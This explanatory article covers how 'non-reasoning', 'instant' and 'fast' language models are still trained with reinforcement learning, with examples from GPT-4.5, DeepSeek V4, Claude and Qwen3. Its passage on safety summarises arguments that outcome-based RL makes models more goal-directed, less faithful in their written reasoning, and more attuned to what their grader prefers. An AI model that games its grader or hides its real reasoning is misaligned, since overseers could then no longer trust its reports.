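# Reinforcement learning in non-reasoning and fast AI models

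## What "non-reasoning", "fast" and "trained with reinforcement learning" mean

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by trial and error. The system produces an output, a person or program scores it, and training adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, the output is text. Nearly every chat model on the market has been trained with some form of RL, including those sold as "non-reasoning", "non-thinking", "instant", "fast" or "mini".

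The labels "non-reasoning" and "fast" describe how a model answers, how quickly the company's servers return the answer, or what it costs. Non-reasoning models have usually had some RL training, although people often take the label to mean they had none.

### The stages of training

A language model uses a very large collection of numbers, called weights, to turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Training changes the weights, which then stay fixed while the model is in use. Suppose a user asks such a model when a train will arrive if it leaves at 14:50 and the journey lasts 95 minutes.

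Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining on a very large body of text, including web pages, books and computer code. At each position the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.02 gives 3.91. The training program works out which small change to each weight would have lowered the penalty, makes those changes and moves on to more text. The result is the base model. Given the train question, it may answer 16:25, or it may produce three more questions about trains, since a page with one such question often contains a whole exercise.

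Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with that problem. Developers collect prompts with example answers, written by people or other models, and train the model to imitate the answers. The penalty is still −ln p, but the text is different and there is far less of it. The weights shift towards answering like an assistant, and the extra train questions disappear. This stage involves no trial and error, because nobody has yet scored the model's own answers.

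Developers usually apply RL during preference training. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to many of these choices so that it estimates, as a single number, how much a rater would like any given answer. The chat model then writes its own answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the update shifts the weights so that higher-scoring answers become more probable. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters like to see the sum set out in a sentence, the model will drift towards doing that. But the procedure doesn't check the arrival time, so a fluent, wrong answer of 16:15 may well outscore a curt, correct answer of 16:25. Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model on the rated pairs themselves. DPO has the same purpose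 as RLHF, but it isn't RL in the strict sense because the model doesn't generate new answers and learn from their scores.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the raters' opinion with a check of whether the answer is correct. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the procedure as very similar to RLHF, except that a scoring function can replace the reward model and give a positive reward for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The invented model now attempts the train question eight times. Five attempts end in 16:25 and earn a reward of 1, and three end in other answers and earn 0. The update makes attempts like the five correct ones more probable. The reward applies to the whole attempt, including any working the model wrote. Training therefore strengthens habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as converting 95 minutes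 to an hour and 35, without anyone showing the model what good working looks like.

Training recipes vary, and developers can leave stages out. According to a chapter summary from the publisher Manning, the field is converging on a careful sequence of instruction tuning (a form of SFT), RLHF and large-scale RLVR, though the recipes are expected to keep changing. In *Lecture 5*, which accompanies the textbook, Lambert draws the sequence as a cake, with pretraining at the bottom, SFT above it and RL on top. RLHF and RLVR both belong to the top layer, so a model trained with only RLHF, the older of the two, has still had RL.

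### Training, thinking tokens and speed

A product label can refer to the training history just described, to thinking tokens, or to serving. Thinking tokens are the working that some models write before the answer, usually in a marked block. Serving covers how fast the tokens arrive and what the customer pays for them. A reader who knows about one of these can infer very little about the others.

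The effects of training are stored in a model's weights, and no setting removes them, but whether a model writes thinking tokens depends partly on settings. Together AI, a company that runs other developers' models for customers, groups reasoning models by behavior in its documentation. Some always write thinking tokens, hybrid models accept a parameter that turns thinking on or off, and others take an instruction to use low, medium or high effort. A customer who turns off a hybrid model's thinking still gets an answer from the same weights, including every effect of RL. Speed depends on how much arithmetic the hardware must do for each token and how many customers share the hardware, so it doesn't show how the developer trained the model.

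A model that writes thinking tokens was not necessarily trained with RLVR. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), researchers had models write long reasoning before each reply and trained them with the kind of reward model used in RLHF, so the models learned to think without anyone checking whether an answer was correct. Across 40 training runs on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, this beat standard RLHF by 3 to 7 points on three chat benchmarks. The method also worked when applied directly to a base model, without SFT first.

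A model that produces thinking blocks did not necessarily learn to think through RL. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* compares nine thinking models with their base models. Four of the nine learned to think through RL, four through SFT on another model's outputs, and one through a mixture. A user who saw only the thinking blocks could not easily tell how each model was trained.

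A non-reasoning model can also be slow and expensive. GPT-4.5 wrote no thinking tokens, but it was both because it was very large. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) reports that OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for the model. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost $15 and $60 at the time. When Willison asked GPT-4.5 to write code for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, the response took 112 seconds.

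### GPT-4.5 and how "non-reasoning" came to suggest "no RL"

GPT-4.5 is the most useful historical case because OpenAI presented it as a non-reasoning model and, on the same day, 27 February 2025, reported training it with RL. OpenAI called it "our last non-chain-of-thought model", as Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) reported (a chain of thought is the working that thinking tokens contain). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) says that the model "doesn't think before it responds". It also says that OpenAI combined new supervision techniques with SFT and RLHF, using methods like those for its earlier chat model GPT-4o. OpenAI (2025) repeated this on the first page of the system card, the safety document that accompanied the release.

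Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who tried GPT-4.5 before its release, wrote on X that it was trained with pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, "so this is not yet a reasoning model". Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price*, a blog's copy of a VentureBeat article, quotes the post, which agrees with what OpenAI published. Karpathy adds that for mathematics and code "training with RL and gaining thinking is incredibly important", and he expects OpenAI to do that next. RLHF is also reinforcement learning, but here he uses "RL" only for the kind that trains a model to reason, so newcomers may think GPT-4.5 was trained without any reinforcement learning.

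The narrower use of the word grew out of changes in how developers trained models. *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) lists what developers concentrated on each year, with RLHF for 2022 and RLVR for 2025. From late 2024, with OpenAI's o1 and then the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, developers began running RL on checkable tasks at a much larger scale. Karpathy, quoted by Willison, says that models developed strategies resembling reasoning under this training, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. He adds that RLVR improved capability so much for its cost that developers gave it computing power they had meant for pretraining. By then RLHF was a short, routine stage near the end of the process, and people stopped mentioning it. "Reasoning model" came to mean a model that had gone through the long RLVR stage. "Non-reasoning model" should have meant one that had not,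 but it was easy to take it to mean a model trained without any RL.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 announcement made it easier to assume that non-reasoning models are trained without reinforcement learning. It divides progress into two "paradigms", unsupervised learning (which produced GPT-4.5) and reasoning (which produced o1). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits under neither, although OpenAI routinely used it on the GPT models.

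In early 2025, the label "non-reasoning" was a fair clue that a model had not been through large-scale RL on checkable tasks, but it did not indicate whether the model had been trained with RLHF. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 solved 36.7% of the problems on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 87.3% for the small reasoning model o3-mini at its high setting. RLHF had not given GPT-4.5 the gains that RLVR gave o3-mini.

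Several writers came close to equating non-reasoning with no RL, though none quite wrote it down:

- Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, an article for Fortune, describes the GPT line as the product of ever larger pretraining and reasoning models as pretrained models that then get reinforcement learning. RLHF does not come up. He also writes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a hybrid model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, can answer quickly from "what it has learned in its initial training" alone. If the quick and the slow answers come from one set of weights, that cannot be right.
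- The machine-learning author Andriy Burkov, whom Willison quotes on the disappointing releases of GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4, holds that RL works only where something can assign a reward to the output, and that until recently this meant "math, logic, and code". Assigning a reward to an open-ended chat answer is precisely what the reward model in RLHF is for.
- The podcast AI Explained's *GPT 4.5* episode counts it among "base models", a term that properly excludes anything with SFT or RLHF behind it.

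Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, is more careful. He describes GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 as models trained "without explicit reinforcement learning for reasoning". The words "for reasoning" are easy to drop in retelling, but without them the description would suggest that the models were trained with no explicit reinforcement learning at all. A reader of his newsletter seems to have made a similar mistake, and a reply, apparently from Raschka, explains that almost all models used RLHF in post-training and that reasoning models have RLVR in addition. Raschka infers this for OpenAI's models, since the company published few details after GPT-3, and calls it highly likely.

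### Why the difference matters

Some people who work on AI safety would like developers to stay with models that only predict the next token, because they expect RL on outcomes to make a model more goal-directed. *AGI with RL is bad news for safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model trained only on prediction has no reason to steer towards anything beyond the next token, while one rewarded for the final result has a reason to produce whatever text leads to it. Since planning ahead helps with hard problems, this training should also strengthen planning. The post also predicts that the model's written reasoning will become a less reliable guide to how it reached its answer. There is some support for the general worry. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, credits large amounts of RL with dramatic gains in pursuing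 objectives "in an agentic manner", and OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that RL mainly made a model more sensitive to what its grader preferred. Commenters on the post object that a weaker model that reasons in readable text is easier to oversee than a stronger predictor that does everything internally, and that users will turn a good enough predictor into an agent with a prompt anyway. If a company already sold a popular tier of models without RL, people asking developers for predictor-only models could cite it as a precedent. A "non-reasoning" or "instant" tier can look like one, but it may also have been trained with RL.

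Whether a model counts as a precedent for a predictor-only model depends on how strictly "predictor-only" is defined. The LessWrong author concedes that RLHF is technically a form of RL but does not much mind it, because it steers a model towards being helpful without adding much capability. By that standard, GPT-4.5 would nearly qualify. A stricter definition rules out any training on the outcomes of a model's answers or actions, and GPT-4.5 plainly fails it. A model trained with SFT and DPO has had no RL in the strict sense, but its weights still reflect people's judgments of answers, so someone who wants a pure predictor might reasonably reject it.

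A non-RL model is one whose own training included no RL. Its lineage is also RL-free only if no RL-trained model served as its teacher or supplied a substantial part of its training data. For example, a developer might use SFT to make a base model imitate thousands of worked solutions from a model trained with RLVR. The student is a non-RL model because all of its own training was imitation, but its lineage is not RL-free. RL shaped the model that wrote the solutions, and SFT trains the student to reproduce them, including that model's habits. Whether the student acquires goal-directedness along with the style of working is a separate, empirical question.

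Lineage is also much harder to establish from outside. In announcing GPT-4.5, OpenAI mentioned new techniques for training large models with data derived from smaller ones, but did not name the smaller models. Web text collected in recent years also contains a good deal of chatbot output, so even a base model fresh from pretraining may have learned indirectly from RL-trained models. The definition therefore includes the word "substantial", which leaves some unclear cases that nobody can settle without knowing what was in the training data.

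Developers use these labels inconsistently. One company may call a model "instant" when another would call it a hybrid with thinking switched off. The table gives the usual mechanism behind each label and where developers can apply RL.

| Label | What the customer notices | Usual mechanism | Where RL can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking mode | The answer starts at once, with no thinking block | A switch on the weights of a hybrid model | In the shared weights, which keep the effects of all earlier RL |
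| Instant chat model | Direct, conversational answers | Post-training aimed at answering without thinking tokens | Through RLHF as a rule, as with GPT-4.5, and sometimes through RLVR |
| Mini or flash model | A lower price and quicker replies | A smaller set of weights, often distilled from a larger model | Through an RL-trained teacher, the small model's own RL, or both |
| Fast mode | The same model, with tokens arriving sooner | Faster serving of unchanged weights | Only in the original training, since serving adds no RL and removes none |

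## One set of weights sold under several labels

Developers often give the thinking and non-thinking modes of a hybrid model separate names on the price list, so customers can easily miss that both modes use the same weights, produced by the same RL training.

### How a request switches thinking off

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published enough about its V4 models, released in April 2026, for an outsider to trace a request from the customer's program to the first token of the reply. Customers send requests through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, a request can include a field named "thinking", set to "enabled" or "disabled". Thinking is on unless the customer turns it off. A second field sets the effort to low, high or max.

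The model can't read these fields because its input is a single sequence of tokens. A small program on the server first converts the request into that sequence, following rules called the chat template. The template adds special tokens, called markers, to show where the user's message begins and where the assistant's reply should start. Models that think have two more markers, one to open a thinking block and one to close it. DeepSeek released V4 with Python scripts instead of a template in the usual format, but the scripts do the same job.

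DeepSeek uses the question "What is 2+2?" to explain the format. The table shows the sequence for both settings, with the markers written in words.

| Place in the sequence | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | A start marker and the developer's general instructions | The same |
| Question | A marker for the user, then "What is 2+2?" | The same |
| Start of the reply | A marker for the assistant | The same |
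| Last token of the prompt | The marker that opens a thinking block | The marker that closes a thinking block |
| What the model writes next | "Simple arithmetic.", the closing marker, then "2 + 2 = 4." | The answer alone |

The two prompts differ by one token. The model will most likely write its reasoning after the opening marker and an answer after the closing marker, because the developer trained it on text in that format. With thinking on, the server splits the output at the closing marker and returns the reasoning and the answer to the customer in separate fields.

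Let θ be the weights and x the question. With thinking on, the model draws working z from P(z | x, open; θ) and then an answer y from P(y | x, open, z, close; θ). With thinking off, it draws y directly from P(y | x, close; θ). The switch changes the text the model conditions on, but not θ.

Other developers use slightly different marks. Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a setting named "enable_thinking". When a programmer sets it to false, the chat template inserts an empty thinking block, an opening and a closing marker with nothing between them, before the reply, according to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*. The Qwen team calls this the "hard switch" and says it brings the model's behaviour into line with the earlier Qwen2.5-Instruct models.

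Effort settings can also work through the prompt. At the "max" level, DeepSeek's scripts begin the prompt with a paragraph in plain English. It opens with a demand for "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and includes a request for every intermediate step and rejected hypothesis.

Hosts can also choose different defaults for the same model. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a recipe for running the model on your own hardware with the open-source program vLLM, shows two requests for 17*19. The first has no thinking setting and gets the non-thinking mode. The second turns thinking on, and the model writes out its working before the answer. On DeepSeek's own API, a request with no thinking setting gets the thinking mode. Somebody comparing "DeepSeek V4 Flash" on two services could easily be comparing two modes.

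The model can also use tools (outside programs, such as a search engine) with thinking turned off. DeepSeek's instructions for tool use let it go straight from the closing marker to a tool call. In November 2026 the company opened its web search to outside developers in both modes. The model runs searches and answers with citations when thinking is disabled, and searches and reads pages over several steps of reasoning when it is enabled.

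### What the developers say about their own products

Users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, could switch "extended thinking" on or off. Anthropic explained that the option allows "the very same model to give itself more time" rather than switching to a different model. According to Anthropic's API documentation from that year, developers turned thinking on with a parameter and set a budget, the maximum number of tokens Claude could use for thinking. Claude could use less than the full budget, and often did when the budget was above 32,000 tokens. Anthropic's current pages also describe an effort parameter, which trades thoroughness against the number of tokens in a response.

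In *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert notes that Anthropic's thinking model is its general-purpose model, much like xAI's Grok 3. He found this far cleaner than OpenAI's drop-down menu of separate models at the time.

DeepSeek has used the same two API names first for two separate models and later for two modes of one model. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records that deepseek-chat pointed to V3 from 26 December 2024, and that deepseek-reasoner arrived on 20 January 2025 as the name for R1, which had different weights. On 21 August 2025 DeepSeek moved both names to V3.1, its first hybrid, with deepseek-chat for the non-thinking mode and deepseek-reasoner for the thinking mode. It moved them to three more hybrids later that year.

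When V4 came out on 24 April 2026, DeepSeek pointed both old names at V4-Flash, the smaller of its two new models, and announced that the names would stop working after 24 July (DeepSeek, 2026). Customers who still requested "reasoner" got V4-Flash with thinking on, and those who requested "chat" got it with thinking off.

Software that used the model name deepseek-chat from the end of 2024 until the name expired would have received answers from seven successive models. The first two, V3 and its March 2025 update, had their own weights. The other five, starting in August 2025, shared weights with deepseek-reasoner, so for most of that period it was wrong to assume that "chat" meant a model without R1-style training.

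The newer names don't always refer to the same model either. On 31 July 2026 DeepSeek replaced the model behind deepseek-v4-flash, under the same name, with one of the same size and architecture for which it had redone only the post-training. In September it retired that model and temporarily pointed the name to V4.1-Flash, which has a new architecture. Each replacement changed both modes.

DeepSeek also uses "fast" in two senses. The announcement calls V4-Flash the "fast, efficient, and economical choice", meaning a smaller model, with 284 billion weights against 1.6 trillion for V4-Pro. The model card, DeepSeek (2026), lists three reasoning modes for both sizes and describes the non-thinking mode as "Fast, intuitive responses".

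The evidence is weaker for xAI's more recent models. *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning*, an entry in Microsoft's model catalogue for business customers, describes the product as the "instant-response variant" of xAI's tool-calling model and says that it skips the thinking phase. That fits a single set of weights with thinking switched on or off, which is how Grok 3 worked. But Microsoft does not say that the reasoning and non-reasoning variants share weights, and a developer could also produce such a variant by training a copy further. The entry also says that, as a non-reasoning model, it gives "pattern-matched" answers. A reader could take that to describe a plain predictor, but Microsoft sells the product for agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks with tools.

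### How much of the training survives without thinking

The fact that a model's thinking and non-thinking modes share weights doesn't establish how much its training affects answers written without thinking. RL on long reasoning raises the probability of certain tokens in contexts full of reasoning. The non-thinking mode never produces such contexts, so in principle the gains could be limited to the thinking mode.

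Ma, He and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, tested something close to this in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*. They took DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that always thinks, and started its reply with a fabricated thinking block containing one dummy sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model then wrote its solution. They compared this method, which they called NoThinking, with the model's normal behaviour and with Qwen-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model with the same architecture, on seven sets of problems in competition mathematics, coding and formal theorem proving.

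Their main measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are right, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With eight attempts and two correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79.

On the two theorem-proving sets, NoThinking matched normal thinking at every k while using 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On the other five, it usually did worse than normal thinking on a single attempt but matched it at the largest k. Across all seven sets, NoThinking used 2 to 5.1 times fewer tokens. Qwen-32B-Instruct did clearly worse than NoThinking on five of the seven sets. It caught up as k grew on the other two, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench, though Ma and colleagues suspect that AMC 2023 had become too easy to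 show differences among the three.

So the extra training did show in answers written without a thinking block. Part of the reason is visible in the outputs, where the model still wrote out a worked solution before its final answer. It left out the long search beforehand, with its false starts and checks.

The researchers also gave both methods the same number of tokens. When a reply reached the limit, their program closed any open thinking block and forced the model to state a final answer. With 700 tokens on AMC 2023, NoThinking scored 51.3% and thinking 28.9%. Below about 3,000 tokens, NoThinking generally won regardless of the number of attempts. At around 3,500, thinking was better with one attempt but worse with two or more. Coding was an exception. Thinking did better there with a single attempt even under a low token limit, probably because removing the block saved few tokens. The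 700-token test penalises long thinking, because a model that runs out of tokens halfway through its search has to guess. The result is therefore weak evidence of how good the thinking would have been if the model had been able to finish.

In a further experiment, the researchers ran many short NoThinking attempts in parallel and picked one. For theorem proving, a proof-checking program could pick out a correct attempt, and the results matched full thinking with a seventh of the delay and a quarter of the tokens. OlympiadBench has no such checker, so they used the model's own confidence to choose, and got 55.79% against 54.1% for full thinking, with a ninth of the delay. They measured delay by the longest attempt, so the shorter delay assumes enough hardware to run all the attempts at once. Some other margins were small. On the 2024 AIME exam, NoThinking with the best selection method scored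 50% and thinking scored 46.67%, a difference of one problem in thirty.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about RL, because DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training a Qwen model on text that R1 had written. By the definitions used earlier, that stage is not RL, though the model's lineage does include RL. The ability that survived without the thinking block was therefore one the model had learned by imitating R1. Abilities from a model's own RL seem likely to survive too, since they are also stored in the weights, but Ma and colleagues did not test that. They also couldn't insert a fake thinking block into closed commercial models, so those remain untested. Their method bypasses thinking in a model trained always to think, which makes it a harsher test than using a hybrid model's non-thinking mode.

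### Faster serving of the same model

Turning thinking off shortens the reply, while fast serving delivers the same reply sooner. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes its version as the same model run in a faster configuration, with up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second and no change in intelligence or capabilities. The speedup applies to the rate at which tokens arrive, not to the wait for the first one.

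Fast mode and switching thinking off both shorten the wait for a reply without changing the weights. As an invented example, suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second, and a question takes 2,000 tokens of thinking and 300 of answer. The reply takes 46 seconds. Fast mode at 125 tokens a second cuts this to 18.4 seconds, switching thinking off at the ordinary speed cuts it to 6, and doing both cuts it to 2.4.

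In November 2026 Anthropic offered fast mode on Claude Opus 5.5, and as a research preview on Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, with support for Opus 4.8 due to end on November 30. In the documentation for Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic also lists Claude Fable 5.2 as supporting fast mode and rules out the Sonnet and Haiku models. Fast mode costs more than standard speed, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens on Opus 5.5, and $16 and $80 on Fable 5.2. Each API response reports which speed it ran at, which is useful because an older model, Opus 4.6, can accept a request for fast mode and then run at standard speed.

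Anthropic doesn't say how it gets the extra speed. One well-known way is to use smaller batches. A server normally computes the next token for many customers at once, and each step takes longer when the batch is larger. For example, if a batch of 64 takes 40 milliseconds per step, every customer gets 25 tokens a second and the machine produces 1,600. If a batch of 8 takes 16 milliseconds, every customer gets 62.5 tokens a second, but the machine produces only 500. Each token then takes about three times as much hardware time, which would explain a higher price.

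Speculative decoding speeds up a large model without changing its weights. A small, quick model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes much less time than writing them one by one. A rule for accepting or rejecting the drafted tokens preserves the large model's probabilities. Suppose the large model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, while the small one gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. The server always accepts a drafted B. It accepts a drafted A three times in four (0.6 divided by 0.8) and otherwise writes B. A then appears with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and B with 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, the same as from the large model alone. The small model may have been trained quite differently, but it affects only the speed.

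Some speed-ups change the weights. Quantisation, for example, rounds them to fewer digits so that the arithmetic runs faster. This can change answers slightly, but it doesn't add a training stage or undo one.

The command for fast mode in Claude Code can also change which weights the user gets. If a user types it while working with a model that doesn't support fast mode, such as Sonnet, Claude Code switches to an Opus model.

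### Routers

A router makes that kind of change deliberately. It is a program, often a small model itself, that chooses which model answers each request. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router in ChatGPT chose between a fast model and a separate thinking model. To users this looked much like a hybrid model that sometimes thinks and sometimes doesn't. But the fast model had its own weights, so nobody can infer how it was trained from what OpenAI disclosed about the thinking model. That inference is possible for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose two modes share the same weights.

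The case for routing is that thinking often wastes tokens. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites OptimalThinkingBench, a benchmark with 72 domains in which thinking helps little or not at all, and notes that thinking can make answers to simple factual questions worse. The paper concludes that sending each question to a suitable model is a practical solution.

A single model can also choose its own mode. DeepSeek's V4 format includes a special token that makes the model decide whether a question needs a web search or a direct answer. *AdaptThink* (2025) lets the model decide whether to think. The paper first simplified the Berkeley method by forcing the closing marker as the first token of the reply, which leaves the thinking block completely empty. It found that thinking brought notable gains only on hard problems. It then used RL to train reasoning models to pick the mode according to the question's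 difficulty, aiming for equal or better accuracy with less computation. Because of this training, a model will often answer an easy question at once, like a non-reasoning model.

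## How the non-thinking mode of a hybrid model is trained

The two modes of a hybrid model share weights, so RL that improves the thinking also affects the non-thinking mode. Developers can apply RL directly to the non-thinking answers as well. Alibaba's Qwen team used both kinds of RL on its largest Qwen3 models, and published the order of the training stages and test scores for each mode.

### Qwen3's four stages

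In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen describes four stages of post-training for Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B, which have 235 and 32 billion weights.

The first stage, which Qwen calls the cold start, is a form of SFT. Qwen collected problems in mathematics, code, logic and science, each with a verified answer or a set of tests. It discarded every problem that an older chat model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, could solve without written reasoning. An earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, then wrote several solutions to each remaining problem. Qwen removed solutions with wrong answers, heavy repetition or signs of guessing, and trained the new model to imitate a selection of the rest. It kept this stage short because the aim was only to teach the model to reason at length, and RL would improve that reasoning later. RL had already influenced the new model indirectly, since Qwen had used it to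 train QwQ-32B, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes.

Qwen then ran reasoning RL, which is RLVR on 3,995 problems that the cold start had not used. It updated the weights with GRPO, which scores several answers to the same question and reinforces those that beat the group's average. Over 170 training steps, the 235B model's score on the AIME 2024 exam rose from 70.1% to 85.1%. At this point the model had no non-thinking mode.

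Qwen added the non-thinking mode in another round of SFT, called thinking mode fusion. This round started from the RL-trained weights and mixed thinking and non-thinking examples. To preserve the model's reasoning, Qwen had the RL-trained model answer the cold-start problems again and used the good answers as the thinking examples. The non-thinking examples covered coding, mathematics, translation, creative writing, role-play and other tasks, and each put its answer straight after an empty thinking block. Qwen checked their quality with automatically generated checklists, but it does not say which people or models wrote the examples. Users could also switch modes by typing "/think" or "/no_think" in a message. Qwen trained the model on conversations with several of these flags, in which the reply followed the latest one.

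The last stage, general RL, covered more than 20 kinds of task and rewarded answers in both modes. Qwen used three sources of reward:

- Rules checked things a program can verify, such as whether the answer met a length limit. One task rewarded the model for obeying the "/think" and "/no_think" flags.
- Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared answers with a reference answer and gave them a score.
- A reward model, which Qwen had fitted to human preference data, scored open-ended answers for which no reference existed.

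Training with rules is RLVR and training with a reward model is RLHF, so this stage contained both. Qwen also had the model use tools over several turns, with real feedback from them, and rewarded the outcome. Qwen does not report how it divided the training prompts between the thinking and non-thinking modes.

The scores below are for Qwen3-32B at different points in this sequence. Arena-Hard measures how well answers to general requests match human preferences, IFEval measures instruction following, GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests coding. ToolUse is Qwen's own test.

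| Test | Thinking, after reasoning RL | Non-thinking, after fusion | Non-thinking, after general RL | Thinking, after general RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 88.5 | 92.8 | 93.8 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| ToolUse | 63.3 | 73.2 | 86.5 | 85.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 68.8 | 50.4 | 54.6 | 68.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 28.5 | 31.0 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 31.1 | 31.3 | 65.7 |

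General RL improved the non-thinking mode most at using tools, and clearly at following instructions and answering general requests. On these three tests, it finished within two points of the thinking mode. Its scores on competition mathematics and code barely changed. General RL also made switching between modes more reliable. In a test where flags scattered through a conversation turned thinking on or off, the score for answering in the right mode rose from 88.7 after fusion to 98.9 after general RL.

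It is harder to say how much the earlier reasoning RL contributed to the non-thinking answers, because Qwen did not publish a run that skipped it and went straight to fusion. Qwen3-32B can be compared indirectly with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from the previous generation. Their base models scored almost the same on the MATH benchmark, 61.6% for Qwen3-32B and 62.1% for the older model. After post-training, Qwen3-32B without thinking scored 31.0% on AIME 2024, and the older model scored 18.9%. Something in the newer post-training helped, and reasoning RL is an obvious candidate, but Qwen had also changed the SFT data and added general RL.

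These four stages apply only to the two largest models. Qwen distilled both modes from the large models into the smaller ones, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) also describes.

### How the two modes interfere

Training one mode can change the other. In the table, for example, the thinking mode's AIME 2024 score fell 2.4 points between reasoning RL and the end of training. The Qwen team suspects that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the mode's specialised skill, and says it accepted the loss to make the model more versatile.

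In *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026), Cao, Zhang and Bloem of the University of Amsterdam trained a Qwen3 model on 1,500 examples of long reasoning on Olympiad-level problems and between 375 and 6,000 short solutions to school-level ones. Accuracy in the thinking mode fell as the number of short solutions rose. The proportion of short solutions may not be the whole explanation, because runs with more of them also involved more training overall. Averaged over all the mixtures, alternating between the two kinds of example gave the best accuracy in both modes, though training on the short solutions first did equally well in the thinking mode.

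The thinking mode also interferes with the non-thinking mode. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3-8B with thinking off to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode. Qwen3-8B scored 82.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the older model scored 59.9%. But Qwen3-8B's answers also contained 646 words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which reasoning models write when they check or revise their working, while the older model's answers contained none.

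The two models had different pretraining, so Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment. They trained one copy of the Qwen2.5-7B base model on short solutions only, and another on a mixture of short solutions and long reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. With thinking off, the copy trained on the mixture scored 77.4% on MATH-500, and the other scored 53.1%. The mixture-trained copy also wrote longer answers, averaging 2,971 tokens against 430, and together they contained tens of thousands of reflection words. When they repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, the non-thinking score rose from 21.0% to 42.8%, with a much smaller increase in length. All of this training was SFT, so a model can start reasoning in its non-thinking mode without any RL of its own, although here an RL-trained model had written the reasoning it imitated.

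To keep the modes apart, Wang and colleagues recommend more data, a larger share of short answers, different questions for the two modes, and training on only thinking data before the mixture, which resembles Qwen's order. With 140,000 examples and this order, the average non-thinking answer on MATH-500 was 586 tokens long, and accuracy was the same as when they shuffled all the data together. With 80,000 examples or fewer, the order also shortened the answers, but accuracy fell by 11 to 19 points. At those scales, the reasoning that the researchers were trying to remove had apparently made the non-thinking mode more accurate.

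Qwen soon stopped combining the modes in some releases. About three months after the hybrid models, it released Qwen3-2507 as separate Instruct and Thinking models in three sizes. It describes the Instruct model as the updated version of the earlier non-thinking mode. The 4B Thinking model has no switch, and the default template of a later model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, forces thinking on, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*. The Instruct model has its own weights, which Qwen might have produced by training the hybrid further or by starting again from the base model. The phrase "updated version" would fit either method.

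### RL that teaches a model when to skip thinking

In the models above, the customer chooses the mode. *AdaptThink* and other methods use RL to train the model to choose for itself. The training program usually identifies the chosen mode from the first token of the reply. In AdaptThink and a similar method, AutoThink, a reply that begins with the marker closing a thinking block counts as non-thinking. Another method, Thinkless, adds a special token for short answers.

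The reward then favours correct answers that skip thinking. In a simple version from AutoThink, a correct answer earns 1 with thinking and 2 without, while a wrong answer earns 0 with thinking and −1 without. Let q be the chance that the model is right when it thinks, and p the chance when it answers directly. Thinking earns q on average, and a direct answer earns

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1.

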